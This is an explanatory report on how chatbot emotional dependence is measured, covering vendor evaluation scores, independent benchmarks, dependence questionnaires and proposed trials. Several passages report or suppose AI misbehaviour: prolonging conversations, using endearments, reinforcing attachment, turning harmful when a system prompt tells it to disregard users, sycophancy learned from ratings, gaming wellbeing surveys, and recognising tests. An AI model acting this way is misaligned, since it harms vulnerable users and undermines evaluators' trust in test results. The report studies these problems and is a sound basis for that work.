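The fall from 98.9% to 96.1% means that the share of replies that broke the rules more than tripled, from 1.1% to 3.9%. If a conversation contained 20 replies and violations occurred at random, the share of conversations with at least one violation would rise from about 20% to 55%. Violations probably cluster in conversations that have already gone wrong, so the true shares would be lower. OpenAI found that the fall was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

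These scores don't show how often ChatGPT encourages dependence in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. In tests with real users before the August release, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance, mental health or self-harm, although the simulated conversations had shown significantly worse replies about self-harm. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference. The simulations may be unrealistic, or the live tests may have missed rare failures.

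OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both emotional-reliance tests. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also scored higher than their predecessors on the test for under-18s, but their scores on the test with simulated users did not change significantly. The improvement in long conversations may therefore depend on which model a person uses.

Large improvements should also be interpreted with some caution. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that the October 2025 update raised compliance on emotional reliance from 50% to 97%. This is good evidence that training changed the model's replies, but a test built from an old model's failures covers that model's weak spots, and the new model may have different ones. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across its documents, because it changes its policies,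 prompts and graders over time.

*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and rated it an "unacceptable risk" after it failed in five key areas. This rating doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's scores, because OpenAI reports an average for each kind of risk, while a charity may reasonably fail a product over a few dangerous replies. The two organizations also apply different rules, and parents may care more about the charity's.

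### What Anthropic reports

In its summaries from mid-2026, Anthropic reported little overall change in user wellbeing. It found that Claude Opus 5, released in July, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on a group of tests that included wellbeing and child safety. In September, it reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, while its performance in longer conversations was about the same. The system prompt again improved results on claude.ai.

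These are poor measures of dependence, because the summaries combine wellbeing with other subjects, such as bias and misuse. Anthropic's account of how it protects users is mainly about suicide and self-harm, and about sycophancy. Both are important, but a chatbot could handle a crisis well, never flatter anyone, and still become a lonely person's only company.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. If the effects grew, good test scores would be weaker evidence of how the model treats real users.

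### Independent tests

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the broadest independent test. The researchers defined 809 behaviours, 460 good and 349 bad, and wrote six scenarios for each, three with a teenager and three with an adult. One language model played a user secretly trying to draw out bad behaviour, and another judged the whole conversation. Testing ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

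The models showed the desired behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the undesired ones in only 53.1%. In emotional conversations they often encouraged healthy ways of coping, but avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time and avoided pet names and endearments only 13.3% of the time. They also did badly at supporting learning, often because they did students' thinking for them.

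The 1.7% figure is uncertain. Each behaviour has only 60 conversations across all ten models, so 1.7% probably represents a single conversation. The figure also depends on what the judge counted as soliciting engagement. A question such as "Would you like help planning that phone call?" keeps the user talking, but it may also lead her to phone her sister.

On ImpactBench, models also gave teenagers emotional support free of "dependency-building markers" less often than they gave it to adults, by 20 percentage points. That is the opposite of what OpenAI asks for in its guidelines. But with 30 conversations per age group, the gap is about six conversations, and some gaps that large would appear by chance among more than 800 behaviours. The tested models also lacked some of the protections of a finished product, such as ChatGPT's stricter settings for teenagers.

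Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 80.5% of assessments and disagreed in 6.9%. In a separate check by outside experts, the majority agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, but the experts often disagreed with one another. Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, since reasonable people differ about whether a kind reply is supportive or too intimate.

*INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behaviour, found that every model it tested gave replies that reinforced companionship. The models responded to casual friendliness and intense attachment in much the same supportive tone, and they set fewer boundaries as users became more vulnerable. For example, they corrected users who claimed that the AI was growing as a person, but did not respond to emotional dependence in the same way. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence of a weakness to look for than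 of how current assistants behave.

HumaneBench, released in late 2025 by the company Building Humane Technology, tested how easily instructions could change a model's behaviour. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that 15 models were given 800 prompts on subjects such as body image, relationship stress and unhealthy attachment. Many models scored higher when told to put humane principles first. But the news site ForkLog reported that 67% began to behave harmfully when simply told to disregard people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well under pressure.

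Few people would tell ChatGPT to ignore their wellbeing, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary use. It is more relevant to companion apps, because an app's maker can put such an instruction in the system prompt, where users never see it.

*CompanionBench* (2026) used interactive conversations in Chinese and English to try to distinguish real support from a show of warmth. Models designed for role play ranked near the bottom, although they were the best at creating an immersive experience. This suggests that a chatbot can play a character convincingly and still support the user poorly, perhaps because it affirms a user who needs to be challenged.

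The teams behind the independent tests overlap somewhat. Building Humane Technology helped with ImpactBench, as did Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, who wrote the JAMA Pediatrics viewpoint on chatbots and children. ImpactBench also received funding from Google's charitable arm. Agreement between these tests is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were unconnected.

### Long conversations and months of memory

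A model can respond well at first and badly later in the conversation, which tests of single replies would miss. In one ImpactBench conversation, a model gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, but told the user to turn the job down when pressed for a definite answer. In another, a model first asked a student for his own ideas, but later wrote him a thesis, an outline and the complete essay.

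Longer tests can still miss dependence, because it may develop without a single bad reply. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her day every evening for six months. Each reply is kind and offers a sensible suggestion, so a grader passes it. Over the same months she mentions her friends less and less, and eventually not at all. A grader would notice this change only by comparing conversations that took place months apart.

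Memory could make dependence better or worse. An assistant that remembers the names of a user's friends could ask how they are, while one that remembers only her worries might bring them up every night. Developers could test this by having a simulated user return for 60 conversations and gradually stop mentioning other people, then checking whether the model responds to the change. This would test the model's behaviour, but it couldn't show the effect on a real user's friendships, because a simulated user has none.

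### Rejection, personal choice and competition

Someone may feel turned away when a chatbot encourages him to talk to other people, especially if other people have already let him down. He may stop confiding in the chatbot without confiding in anyone else. This is one reason for a model to keep helping while it suggests other support, and to suggest something specific. "Could you ask your brother to come over on Sunday?" is easier to act on than a list of helplines.

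Making an existing chatbot less warm can also upset users who are attached to it, as the earlier changes to Replika and ChatGPT did. The newsletter EnterpriseAM reported that after GPT-5's release, users complained that its personality was "emotionally distant". The people most upset by such a change may be the ones it was meant to help. A company could reduce the shock by changing a model gradually and warning users, though it shouldn't keep a harmful personality forever just because users are attached to it.

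Adults may also choose a relationship that a developer considers unhealthy. A disabled man who finds most social events exhausting might prefer an hour with a chatbot, and he may be right about what suits him. Under OpenAI's rule for adults, the model must not encourage an exclusive relationship, but it doesn't have to end one that the user wants. A chatbot could raise a concern once, accept his answer, and raise it again only if he describes new harm, such as losing sleep or missing work. Repeated lectures would be condescending and would probably lead him to hide things from the chatbot.

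Companies also have a less admirable reason to hesitate, since a company whose chatbot discourages dependence may lose users to one whose chatbot doesn't. Erika Anderson, who founded Building Humane Technology, called addiction "amazing business" in a TechCrunch interview reposted as *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human well-being*.

The commercial cost of discouraging dependence probably varies by feature. A company loses little revenue by giving up guilt-tripping farewells, but flattery is harder to give up because it makes people more willing to come back. OpenAI is nevertheless putting more weight on having ChatGPT disagree with users when this is warranted, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026. Users who want reliable advice may prefer that, but someone who wants support after a quarrel with his wife can easily switch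 to a more agreeable chatbot. Rules that apply to every company would reduce this competitive pressure, as China's ban on keeping people talking after they ask to leave already does for one feature.

### Do better scores lead to better outcomes?

None of these tests shows that people who use higher-scoring models become less lonely, less dependent or more capable. MIT Media Lab acknowledges this limitation of ImpactBench, noting that a model can pass a test of whether it supports people's agency without making anyone more autonomous. It calls linking scores to real outcomes an essential next step. The lab also cites earlier research in which models that passed conventional safety tests worsened users' outcomes in most of the high-risk scenarios tried.

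The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed a model's behaviour. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that making a model less relationship-seeking may reduce attachment without improving wellbeing, at least within a month. The experiments on flattery are more encouraging because people who got less flattering replies were more willing to make up after a quarrel, but the researchers didn't follow the relationships afterwards.

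OpenAI already tries new versions of ChatGPT on real users before releasing them widely. If it assigned those versions at random and, some months later, asked consenting adults about their friendships, sleep and reliance on ChatGPT, it could check whether the version with the better emotional-reliance score was better for them.

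## How could healthy use be measured?

Healthy use of a chatbot leaves people's wellbeing, relationships and abilities no worse. Measuring it requires evidence on all three and some idea of how people would have fared without the chatbot, so no single number can show whether someone's use is healthy. Most published questionnaires measure only how far people agree with statements adapted from research on addiction. The largest test of such a questionnaire on children involved more than 19,000 pupils but didn't check their scores against a clinician's judgement.

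### Time spent

Time is easy to record, but an hour with a chatbot could be spent on Spanish practice or on avoiding friends. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, wrote a 20-question scale and gave it to 687 Chinese college students. Those who used chatbots for longer tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.30, which means that time and scores shared 9% of their variation. Time is therefore a poor guide even to a student's score on a dependence questionnaire.

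How often people use a chatbot may be a better sign of dependence than how long each session lasts. In a study by Milton and colleagues, young adults who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length did not differ significantly between the two groups. But participants thought of dependence partly as constant use, so frequent users may have called themselves dependent only because they used chatbots often.

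Neither number measures what people use the chatbot for. Hannah Kemp of Surgo Health, which surveyed young Americans about AI and mental health, told WCBM's *Youth and AI* that frequency alone isn't enough to tell good use from bad.

### What people report and what logs record

Most studies ask people how much they use a product, but research on social and other digital media suggests that the answers are often wrong. Parry, Davidson and colleagues, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies*, combined 106 estimates of how closely self-reported use matched logged use. The two correlated only moderately, and people's reports were rarely accurate. Questionnaires about problematic use matched the logs even less closely. This may be because the questionnaires are poor, or because problematic use depends more on control and harm than on hours.

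The errors also tend to go in one direction. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' answers with data they had donated. About 60% gave a roughly correct estimate of their time on the app, and almost all the others overestimated it. People who misjudged how often they used TikTok mostly underestimated it.

Such errors can make a link appear where none exists. Suppose two boys each talk to a chatbot for an hour a day. One worries about his habit and reports two hours, while the other never thinks about it and reports 30 minutes. In a survey, heavier use would appear to go with more worry, although both boys use the chatbot equally.

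With chatbots, people also misreport what they talk about. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared participants' descriptions of their AI use with chat histories they donated afterward. It focused on "oracle" uses, in which people ask a chatbot subjective questions about their own lives. When an oracle use was among a person's three most common uses in the logs, the person had left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. After seeing the analysis of their own chats, 92% of participants agreed that it was accurate, so many had probably forgotten these conversations or not thought of them as a kind of use. Surveys may therefore undercount personal conversations, which are the most relevant to emotional dependence.

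Logs from one chatbot can also miss a person's use of others. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 76.5% of the people who donated ChatGPT histories also used another chatbot more than once a month. People who donate their logs may also be unusual. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users who shared their chats were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The researchers used a Heckman selection model to correct for this, but the method relies on strong assumptions about why people choose to share their chats.

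Still, outside researchers can get logs without a company's cooperation. European data-protection law gives people a right to copies of their own data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect conversation histories from 300 consenting users. The best studies would combine such logs, which record what people did, with surveys on whether they wanted to do it.

### Dependence questionnaires

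*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a psychiatrist's review of the field, found at least seven questionnaires, and more have appeared since. The table shows some of the main ones. For most, researchers add up the answers, and a higher total means more dependence.

| Scale | Questions and scoring | Example of a statement or topic | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
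| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 questions | Becoming fully absorbed in the chatbot | 1,040 Taiwanese adults |
| Problematic Use of Conversational AI (PUCAI-6) | 6 questions, each scored 1 to 5 | One question for each of six signs of addiction | Not given in Vasiliu's review |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 questions, each scored 1 to 7 | "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable" | Includes university students |
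| LLM-D12 | 12 questions, each scored 1 to 6 | "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" | Versions in several languages |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 questions, each scored 1 to 6 | Loss of control, withdrawal, changes in mood, harm | Chinese college students |
| AIDep-22 | 22 questions, each scored 1 to 5 | "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first" | Chinese undergraduates |
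| AI Dependence Scale | 5 questions, each scored 1 to 4 | "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence" | Chinese adolescents and students |
| PUGAIS-8 | 8 questions, each scored 1 to 4 | Trying and failing to cut down | Chinese schoolchildren |

The scales differ in what they count as dependence. The LLM-D12, which *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) prints in English, has separate statements about relying on a chatbot for decisions and treating it as a companion. A manager who checks every decision with Claude could score high on the first set and low on the second. In *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) divided the AIDep-22 into four parts: emotional dependence, functional dependence, cognitive dependence and loss of control.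 Reporting these scores separately is more useful than adding them up, because a student who copies answers needs different help from one who can't sleep without a chatbot.

The same scale can mean different things in different studies. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* treats scores on the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale as showing a degree of reliance, and explicitly not as evidence of addiction or problematic use. The scale has no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, so a score can't show that someone has a disorder.

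*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that the questions often didn't match what the researchers claimed to measure. One scale combined difficulty in stopping, seeing ChatGPT as "an intimate friend", and simply preferring it for finding information. Another mostly measured trust in a chatbot's answers but called it "functional dependence". One study included seven questions adapted from a scale for fast-food addiction.

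A scale can also miss people who think they have a problem. In the study by Milton and colleagues, participants who described themselves as dependent typically gave the lowest possible answer to a statement about being unable to bear losing access to chatbots. Their typical answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4, which leans towards disagreement.

Scores on AI dependence scales may partly reflect a person's general relationship with technology. On the scale by Chen and colleagues, students' scores correlated at 0.51 with social media addiction but only 0.36 with how often they used chatbots. Some of that difference is probably because the two addiction questionnaires have similar questions and formats. But it also fits Vasiliu's concern that broader problems with internet use may raise scores on these scales and be mistaken for problems with AI.

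### A scale tested on schoolchildren

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test on children in *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*. They adapted a smartphone addiction questionnaire for AI and gave it to pupils in 72 schools in Wenzhou, China. After excluding children who had never used generative AI, they analysed answers from 19,484 pupils in Grades 4 to 9, whose average age was 12.

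The final version, the PUGAIS-8, has eight statements. Some are about whether a child has tried and failed to cut down, sleeps less because of using AI at bedtime, or does worse at school because of it. Each answer scores from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree", so totals run from 8 to 32.

Answers to the eight questions were highly consistent with one another. Researchers usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.94 out of a possible 1. When questions have similar spreads of answers, it is roughly:

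alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. Eight questions with an average correlation of 0.66 give an alpha of 0.94. Asking the same thing eight times in slightly different words would also produce a high alpha, so consistency doesn't show that a scale measures dependence. Wang and colleagues found two questions so closely related that they may overlap.

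Children with higher scores had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and insomnia, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.40, which is some evidence that the scale measures something important. The scale also appeared to work similarly for boys and girls and for children aged 9 to 10, 11 to 12 and 13 to 15. However, by one standard measure, the statistical model fitted the answers poorly throughout. The researchers didn't interview children about how they understood the questions or repeat the questionnaire later to see whether scores were stable.

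Wang and colleagues suggest a threshold score of 20.5 but warn against using it for screening. They used the children's answers to sort them into three groups, with 7.2% in the highest-scoring group, and then looked for the total score that best identified that group. The threshold identified it very accurately, but only because the group and the total came from the same eight answers. Researchers would need outside evidence, such as interviews, school records or parents' reports of sleep, to find out whether the children above the threshold have a problem.

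A total score can also hide serious problems. A girl who strongly agrees that she can't cut down, loses sleep and does worse at school, but strongly disagrees with the other five statements, scores 17. A boy who mildly agrees with any five statements and mildly disagrees with the rest scores 21. Only the boy is above the threshold, though the girl's answers are more worrying.

At the other end, 37.8% of the children had the lowest possible score, so the scale can't distinguish among them or show whether any improve.

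Other evidence on adolescents is thinner. Vasiliu reports that a study of Chinese adolescents found AI dependence in 17% at first and 24% after a semester, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had formally validated the study's threshold for dependence. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* used questions about craving another person, reworded to refer to AI. The researchers had five experts check the wording and tested the questions before the survey. This is good practice, but experts can only judge whether a question seems relevant, not whether a high score predicts harm.

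### Are the signs of addiction the right signs?

Many of the scales borrow from the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who argues in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?* that any behaviour with six features can count as an addiction. The table shows how each feature might appear in chatbot use and how harmless use could resemble it.

| Feature | Possible sign of a problem | Harmless use that could look similar |
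|---|---|---|
| Salience: the activity dominates a person's life | Thinking about a companion all through lessons | Planning a story to write with a chatbot |
| Tolerance: needing more for the same effect | Needing ever longer chats to calm down | Using AI more after learning what it can do |
| Withdrawal: feeling bad without it | Panic when the app is down | Annoyance when a work tool is down |
| Relapse: returning after trying to stop | Deleting the app and reinstalling it every week | Reinstalling it for a new course |
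| Conflict: harm to other parts of life | Skipping school to keep talking | A disagreement with a parent who dislikes AI |
| Mood modification: using it to change how one feels | Being unable to calm down any other way | Cheering up after a funny conversation |

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that researchers have been too quick to treat heavy ChatGPT use as an addiction. They found at least four scales for it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They say that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of harm, loss of control, distress and difficulty functioning, which research on chatbots had not provided. They worry that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

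Their strongest point is that a borrowed questionnaire can't test the idea it was built on. If researchers ask only about signs of addiction and add up the answers, some people will always score highest, whether or not chatbots are addictive. Vasiliu, who takes the possibility of harm seriously, makes much the same criticism. The title of *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) suggests that research on social media has met a similar problem.

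But some people could still have had a problem, even though good evidence was lacking in early 2025. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) responded to the criticism by analysing 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use, in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. One person kept deleting and reinstalling an app, had lost interest in old hobbies and felt that only the chatbot relieved stress.

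These accounts are decent evidence that some people lose control of their chatbot use and suffer for it, but weaker evidence that such use has the structure of an addiction. Shen and colleagues searched for posts using words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and sorted the symptoms partly using Griffiths's list, so a match was likely. Even so, the symptoms they counted don't include tolerance, one of the six features Griffiths's definition requires.

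Some clinicians also disagree with the sceptics. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots to drugs that many people use without trouble but others use compulsively and harmfully. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* interprets one patient's chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, but acknowledges that the case can't establish what caused the illness. The patient was also under stress, withdrawn and sleeping badly.

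Researchers also disagree about individual criteria. *Insufficient Evidence to Claim Salience/Preoccupation as a Peripheral Criterion of Addictive Disorder* (2026) defends the importance of preoccupation in reply to another analysis by Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues. This matters for chatbots because enthusiasm can also make people preoccupied. If preoccupation counts as much as harm, a teenager who loves writing fantasy stories with AI will look more dependent than he is.

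The term "chatbot addiction" may be too broad. Demetrovics, Czakó and colleagues (2026) advise caution with terms such as "smartphone addiction", because people have problems with particular applications and not with the device. By the same reasoning, "chatbot addiction" could cover both a student who can't start an essay without a chatbot and a man who can't leave a virtual girlfriend.

As a provisional alternative, Vasiliu suggests looking for loss of control, difficulty functioning, reliance on the chatbot to manage emotions, and continued use despite known harm. Loss of control together with harm should count most, because relying on a chatbot for comfort may do someone good. A school or clinic could then help a girl who can't stop using a chatbot and isn't sleeping, without first deciding whether she has an addiction. Neither main diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR or the ICD-11, recognises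 a disorder of chatbot use.

### Screening for a rare problem

Even a good questionnaire would mostly flag people who aren't dependent if dependence is rare. Suppose 1% of users are dependent, and a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It then correctly flags 90% of dependent people and correctly clears 95% of the others. For 10,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
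|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not dependent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 people flagged, or about 15%, would be dependent. If a school telephoned the parents of every pupil flagged, it would needlessly alarm more than five families for each one it helped. But the test would be good at ruling dependence out, since only about one in 1,000 of the people it cleared would be dependent.

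The same test would work much better in a clinic. If 30% of patients who came about their chatbot use were dependent, about 89% of those the test flagged would be dependent. A school could improve its results by offering flagged pupils a conversation with a counsellor, provided the counsellor looked for different evidence. A second, similar questionnaire would help less, because a child who misunderstood a question once would probably misunderstand it again.

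False positives also inflate estimates of how common dependence is, as they can with OpenAI's classifiers. In the example, the test flags 5.85% of users, nearly six times the true rate. Researchers who know how accurate the test is can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, this gives the correct answer of 1%. But if the researchers wrongly believed the rate was 4%, they would calculate 2.2%, and if they believed it was 6%, they would get a negative number. Estimating how common a rare problem is therefore requires knowing the test's false-alarm rate very precisely. The main chatbot scales have not been compared with an outside diagnosis that could supply that rate.

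### Wellbeing scales, reports during the day and tests without AI

Wellbeing scales avoid some of these problems because they don't mention AI. Wang and colleagues used three common medical scales, for depression, anxiety and insomnia. Researchers can give the same questions to people who never use chatbots, which they can't do with a question about missing a chatbot. But exams, illness and break-ups also affect the answers, so a poor score doesn't show that a chatbot caused it.

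The choice of scale can also change the result. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found a link between chatbot use and later loneliness on only the narrower of two measures, so researchers should choose their main measure beforehand.

Short reports during the day can show when a chatbot helps. A phone might ask a teenager at a few random times how lonely he feels, whom he is with and what he has just been doing. This relies less on memory than a monthly survey does. Asking only after a chat would record the relief but miss how he feels the next morning. Frequent questions are a nuisance, and someone who is miserable or deep in a conversation may be the least likely to answer.

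To measure skills, researchers need to see what people can do without AI. Every few months, they could ask a programmer to find bugs in unfamiliar code on her own, using new tasks of equal difficulty each time. They would need to compare her results with those of similar programmers who use AI less, since she might improve through experience but still learn less than she would have with less AI. She should also do some tasks with an AI that makes occasional mistakes, because noticing them is part of using AI well.

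Researchers could test dependence more directly with a planned break than by asking people to imagine one. If participants agree to spend a weekend without their chatbot, researchers can record whether they sleep, see friends and cope with problems. Missing the chatbot would be weak evidence of dependence, but being unable to get through the weekend without it would be much stronger. Researchers would first need to arrange another source of help for anyone who might be in danger without the chatbot.

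### What would the person have done otherwise?

Most measures lack a fair comparison. Suppose a 16-year-old talks to ChatGPT for half an hour after a quarrel with her mother, then rates her loneliness at 5 out of 10. Whether the chat helped depends on what she would have done without it.

| What Ella would have done | Loneliness without the chat | Effect of the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Phoned a friend | 3 | 2 points worse |
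| Watched videos alone | 6 | 1 point better |
| Lain awake and talked to no one | 7 | 2 points better |

Her conversation and her rating are the same in every row, so a researcher couldn't distinguish these cases using a log or a survey taken that evening. If each case applied to a third of girls, the chat would reduce loneliness slightly on average but make a third of them lonelier. A fair report would give both the average change and the share of girls who became lonelier.

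People find this comparison hard to make for themselves. Phang and colleagues report that OpenAI's user survey asked people how using ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with others. The answers are useful, but respondents can't know what their year would have been like without ChatGPT. In the Replika trial, people who thought the chatbot had helped their relationships showed no matching change in social health.

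Random assignment can show whether a chatbot displaces company across a group of users. Researchers could, with consent, make the chatbot unavailable on a few randomly chosen evenings and ask the next day what people did instead. The chatbot was probably displacing company if they mostly phoned friends, but not if they mostly watched television. Measuring whether friendships fade over months would require a longer trial.

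### Age, disability and purpose

The same answer on a dependence scale can mean different things for different people. A blind man who uses an assistant to read his post could truthfully agree that he always needs it to be available and feels anxious without it. He would score high on several scales, but the assistant makes him more independent. A better question is whether he can do more of what he wants than he could before. The same question applies to someone with dyslexia who uses AI to write emails, although it may also be worth asking whether she wants to improve her own writing.

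Researchers shouldn't assume that all use by disabled people is healthy. An autistic teenager might practise a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then have it with a classmate, or might practise every day and never speak to the classmate. A measure that covered only his use of the chatbot wouldn't show whether he had spoken to the classmate.

Being able to do a task without AI matters more for children than for most adults, because children need those skills for later lessons. Young children may also struggle to answer survey questions. A 9-year-old may not know whether AI has worsened her sleep, so a parent's report or a sleep tracker could be more reliable. But a 16-year-old knows better than his parents whom he confides in.

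The outcome that matters most depends on what people use the assistant for. For homework, it is what a student can do without the assistant. For companionship, it is loneliness and time spent with other people. For advice, it is whether the person later thinks the decision was a good one. A single score for all of these would be nearly useless, because a chatbot could improve a student's mathematics while also making her sleep less.

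### A study that could answer the main questions

A decisive study would follow teenagers for a year and randomly assign some of them to use chatbots differently. It would be wrong to give companions to children who don't want them, so the researchers should recruit 13- to 17-year-olds who already discuss personal matters with an assistant. They could assign whole schools to one of three groups:

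- Pupils carry on as usual.
- Pupils use a version of the assistant that doesn't claim feelings or try to prolong conversations.
- Pupils get help to replace some of their personal chats with other activities, such as a club or a weekly call with a friend.

Comparing the altered assistant with the usual one would show whether its design matters. Comparing pupils assigned to cut back with those assigned to carry on would show whether replacing some chats improves their lives, though part of any benefit could come from the new activities. As in the French trial, the analysis would keep all pupils in their assigned groups, even those who ignored the instructions.

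Assigning whole schools is important because friends affect one another. If a girl gives up her evening chats with an AI assistant but her best friend doesn't, she may have nobody to call. Assigning whole schools also means the study needs more people. By the rule of thumb used for the earlier trials, detecting a difference of 0.1 SD takes 1,600 people in each group at the end of the study. Three groups would need 4,800, or 6,400 at the start if a quarter dropped out.

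Pupils at the same school also resemble one another, so each adds less information than a stranger would. The required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (pupils per school − 1) × similarity within schools

In the Chinese survey, the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar scores are within schools, was 0.023. With 50 pupils per school, that would more than double the number of pupils needed, to over 13,000. Studying rare problems would take even more pupils. For example, detecting a fall in dependence from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,800 in each group before allowing for dropouts or similarity within schools. A smaller study could therefore measure loneliness well but would have to treat dependence as a secondary outcome.

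The researchers should publish their main outcomes and analysis methods before the study begins. If they tested 20 unrelated outcomes and chatbots affected none, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one looked statistically significant. They might choose loneliness after 12 months as the main outcome, with sleep, time with friends and unaided schoolwork as secondary outcomes. Interviewers who didn't know a pupil's group could assess problematic use in everyone with a high questionnaire score and in a random sample of the rest. This would also finally show how accurate the questionnaire is.

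Logs would show whether pupils actually changed their use. Pupils and parents would have to consent, and the logs should cover every chatbot a pupil uses, because someone who cuts down on ChatGPT may move to another app. To protect privacy, software could label conversations on the pupil's own device and send only the labels. The researchers would need to explain beforehand when they would act on signs of danger and whom they would tell, because telling a parent would make things worse for some pupils.

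Such a trial would probably miss some of the most isolated teenagers, because it would require a parent's consent. The assistants would also change during the year. If the changes reached every group, the comparison would still be valid, but the results would describe products that companies had partly replaced. A year is also too short to show how confiding in a chatbot at 13 affects friendships at 25.

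### What a company could track instead of engagement

A company could run a simpler version of this by inviting a random sample of users each month to answer a few questions about whether they use the product more than they want to, whether they have lost sleep or time with people because of it, and whether it helped with what they came for. It should ask the same people again three and six months later, including those who have stopped using the product. OpenAI has shown that it can link survey answers to usage.

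The most useful figure would be the share of users who report both trouble controlling their use and harm from it. A company could publish it separately for teenagers, adults and the heaviest users, so that an overall average doesn't hide a problem in one group. Before releasing a new personality or memory feature widely, the company could give it to a random group of users and check the figure after several months, along with loneliness and sleep. If people returned more often but more of them wished they could stop, the company would have a good reason not to release the feature.

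A company could game any such measure, sometimes without meaning to. A survey that appeared straight after comforting chats would make the product look better than it is. A company could also raise its average by losing unhappy users. Suppose 90 users rate their wellbeing at 7 out of 10 and 10 users rate it at 2, for an average of 6.5. If those 10 leave, the average rises to 7 even though nobody is better off.

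Training a model directly on the survey would be riskier still. Thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and a model rewarded when users report feeling well might learn to reassure them that their habits are fine. A count of how often a chatbot suggests seeing friends would be even easier to exploit, because the chatbot could add the suggestion to every reply while users ignored it.

A company can make the survey harder to game by keeping the results out of the model's training and using them only to decide whether to release a change. It should also let outsiders choose some of the questions, set the timing and contact former users themselves. The outsiders could compare the answers with evidence that is harder for a chatbot to influence, such as sleep records or the number of evenings people spent with other people.
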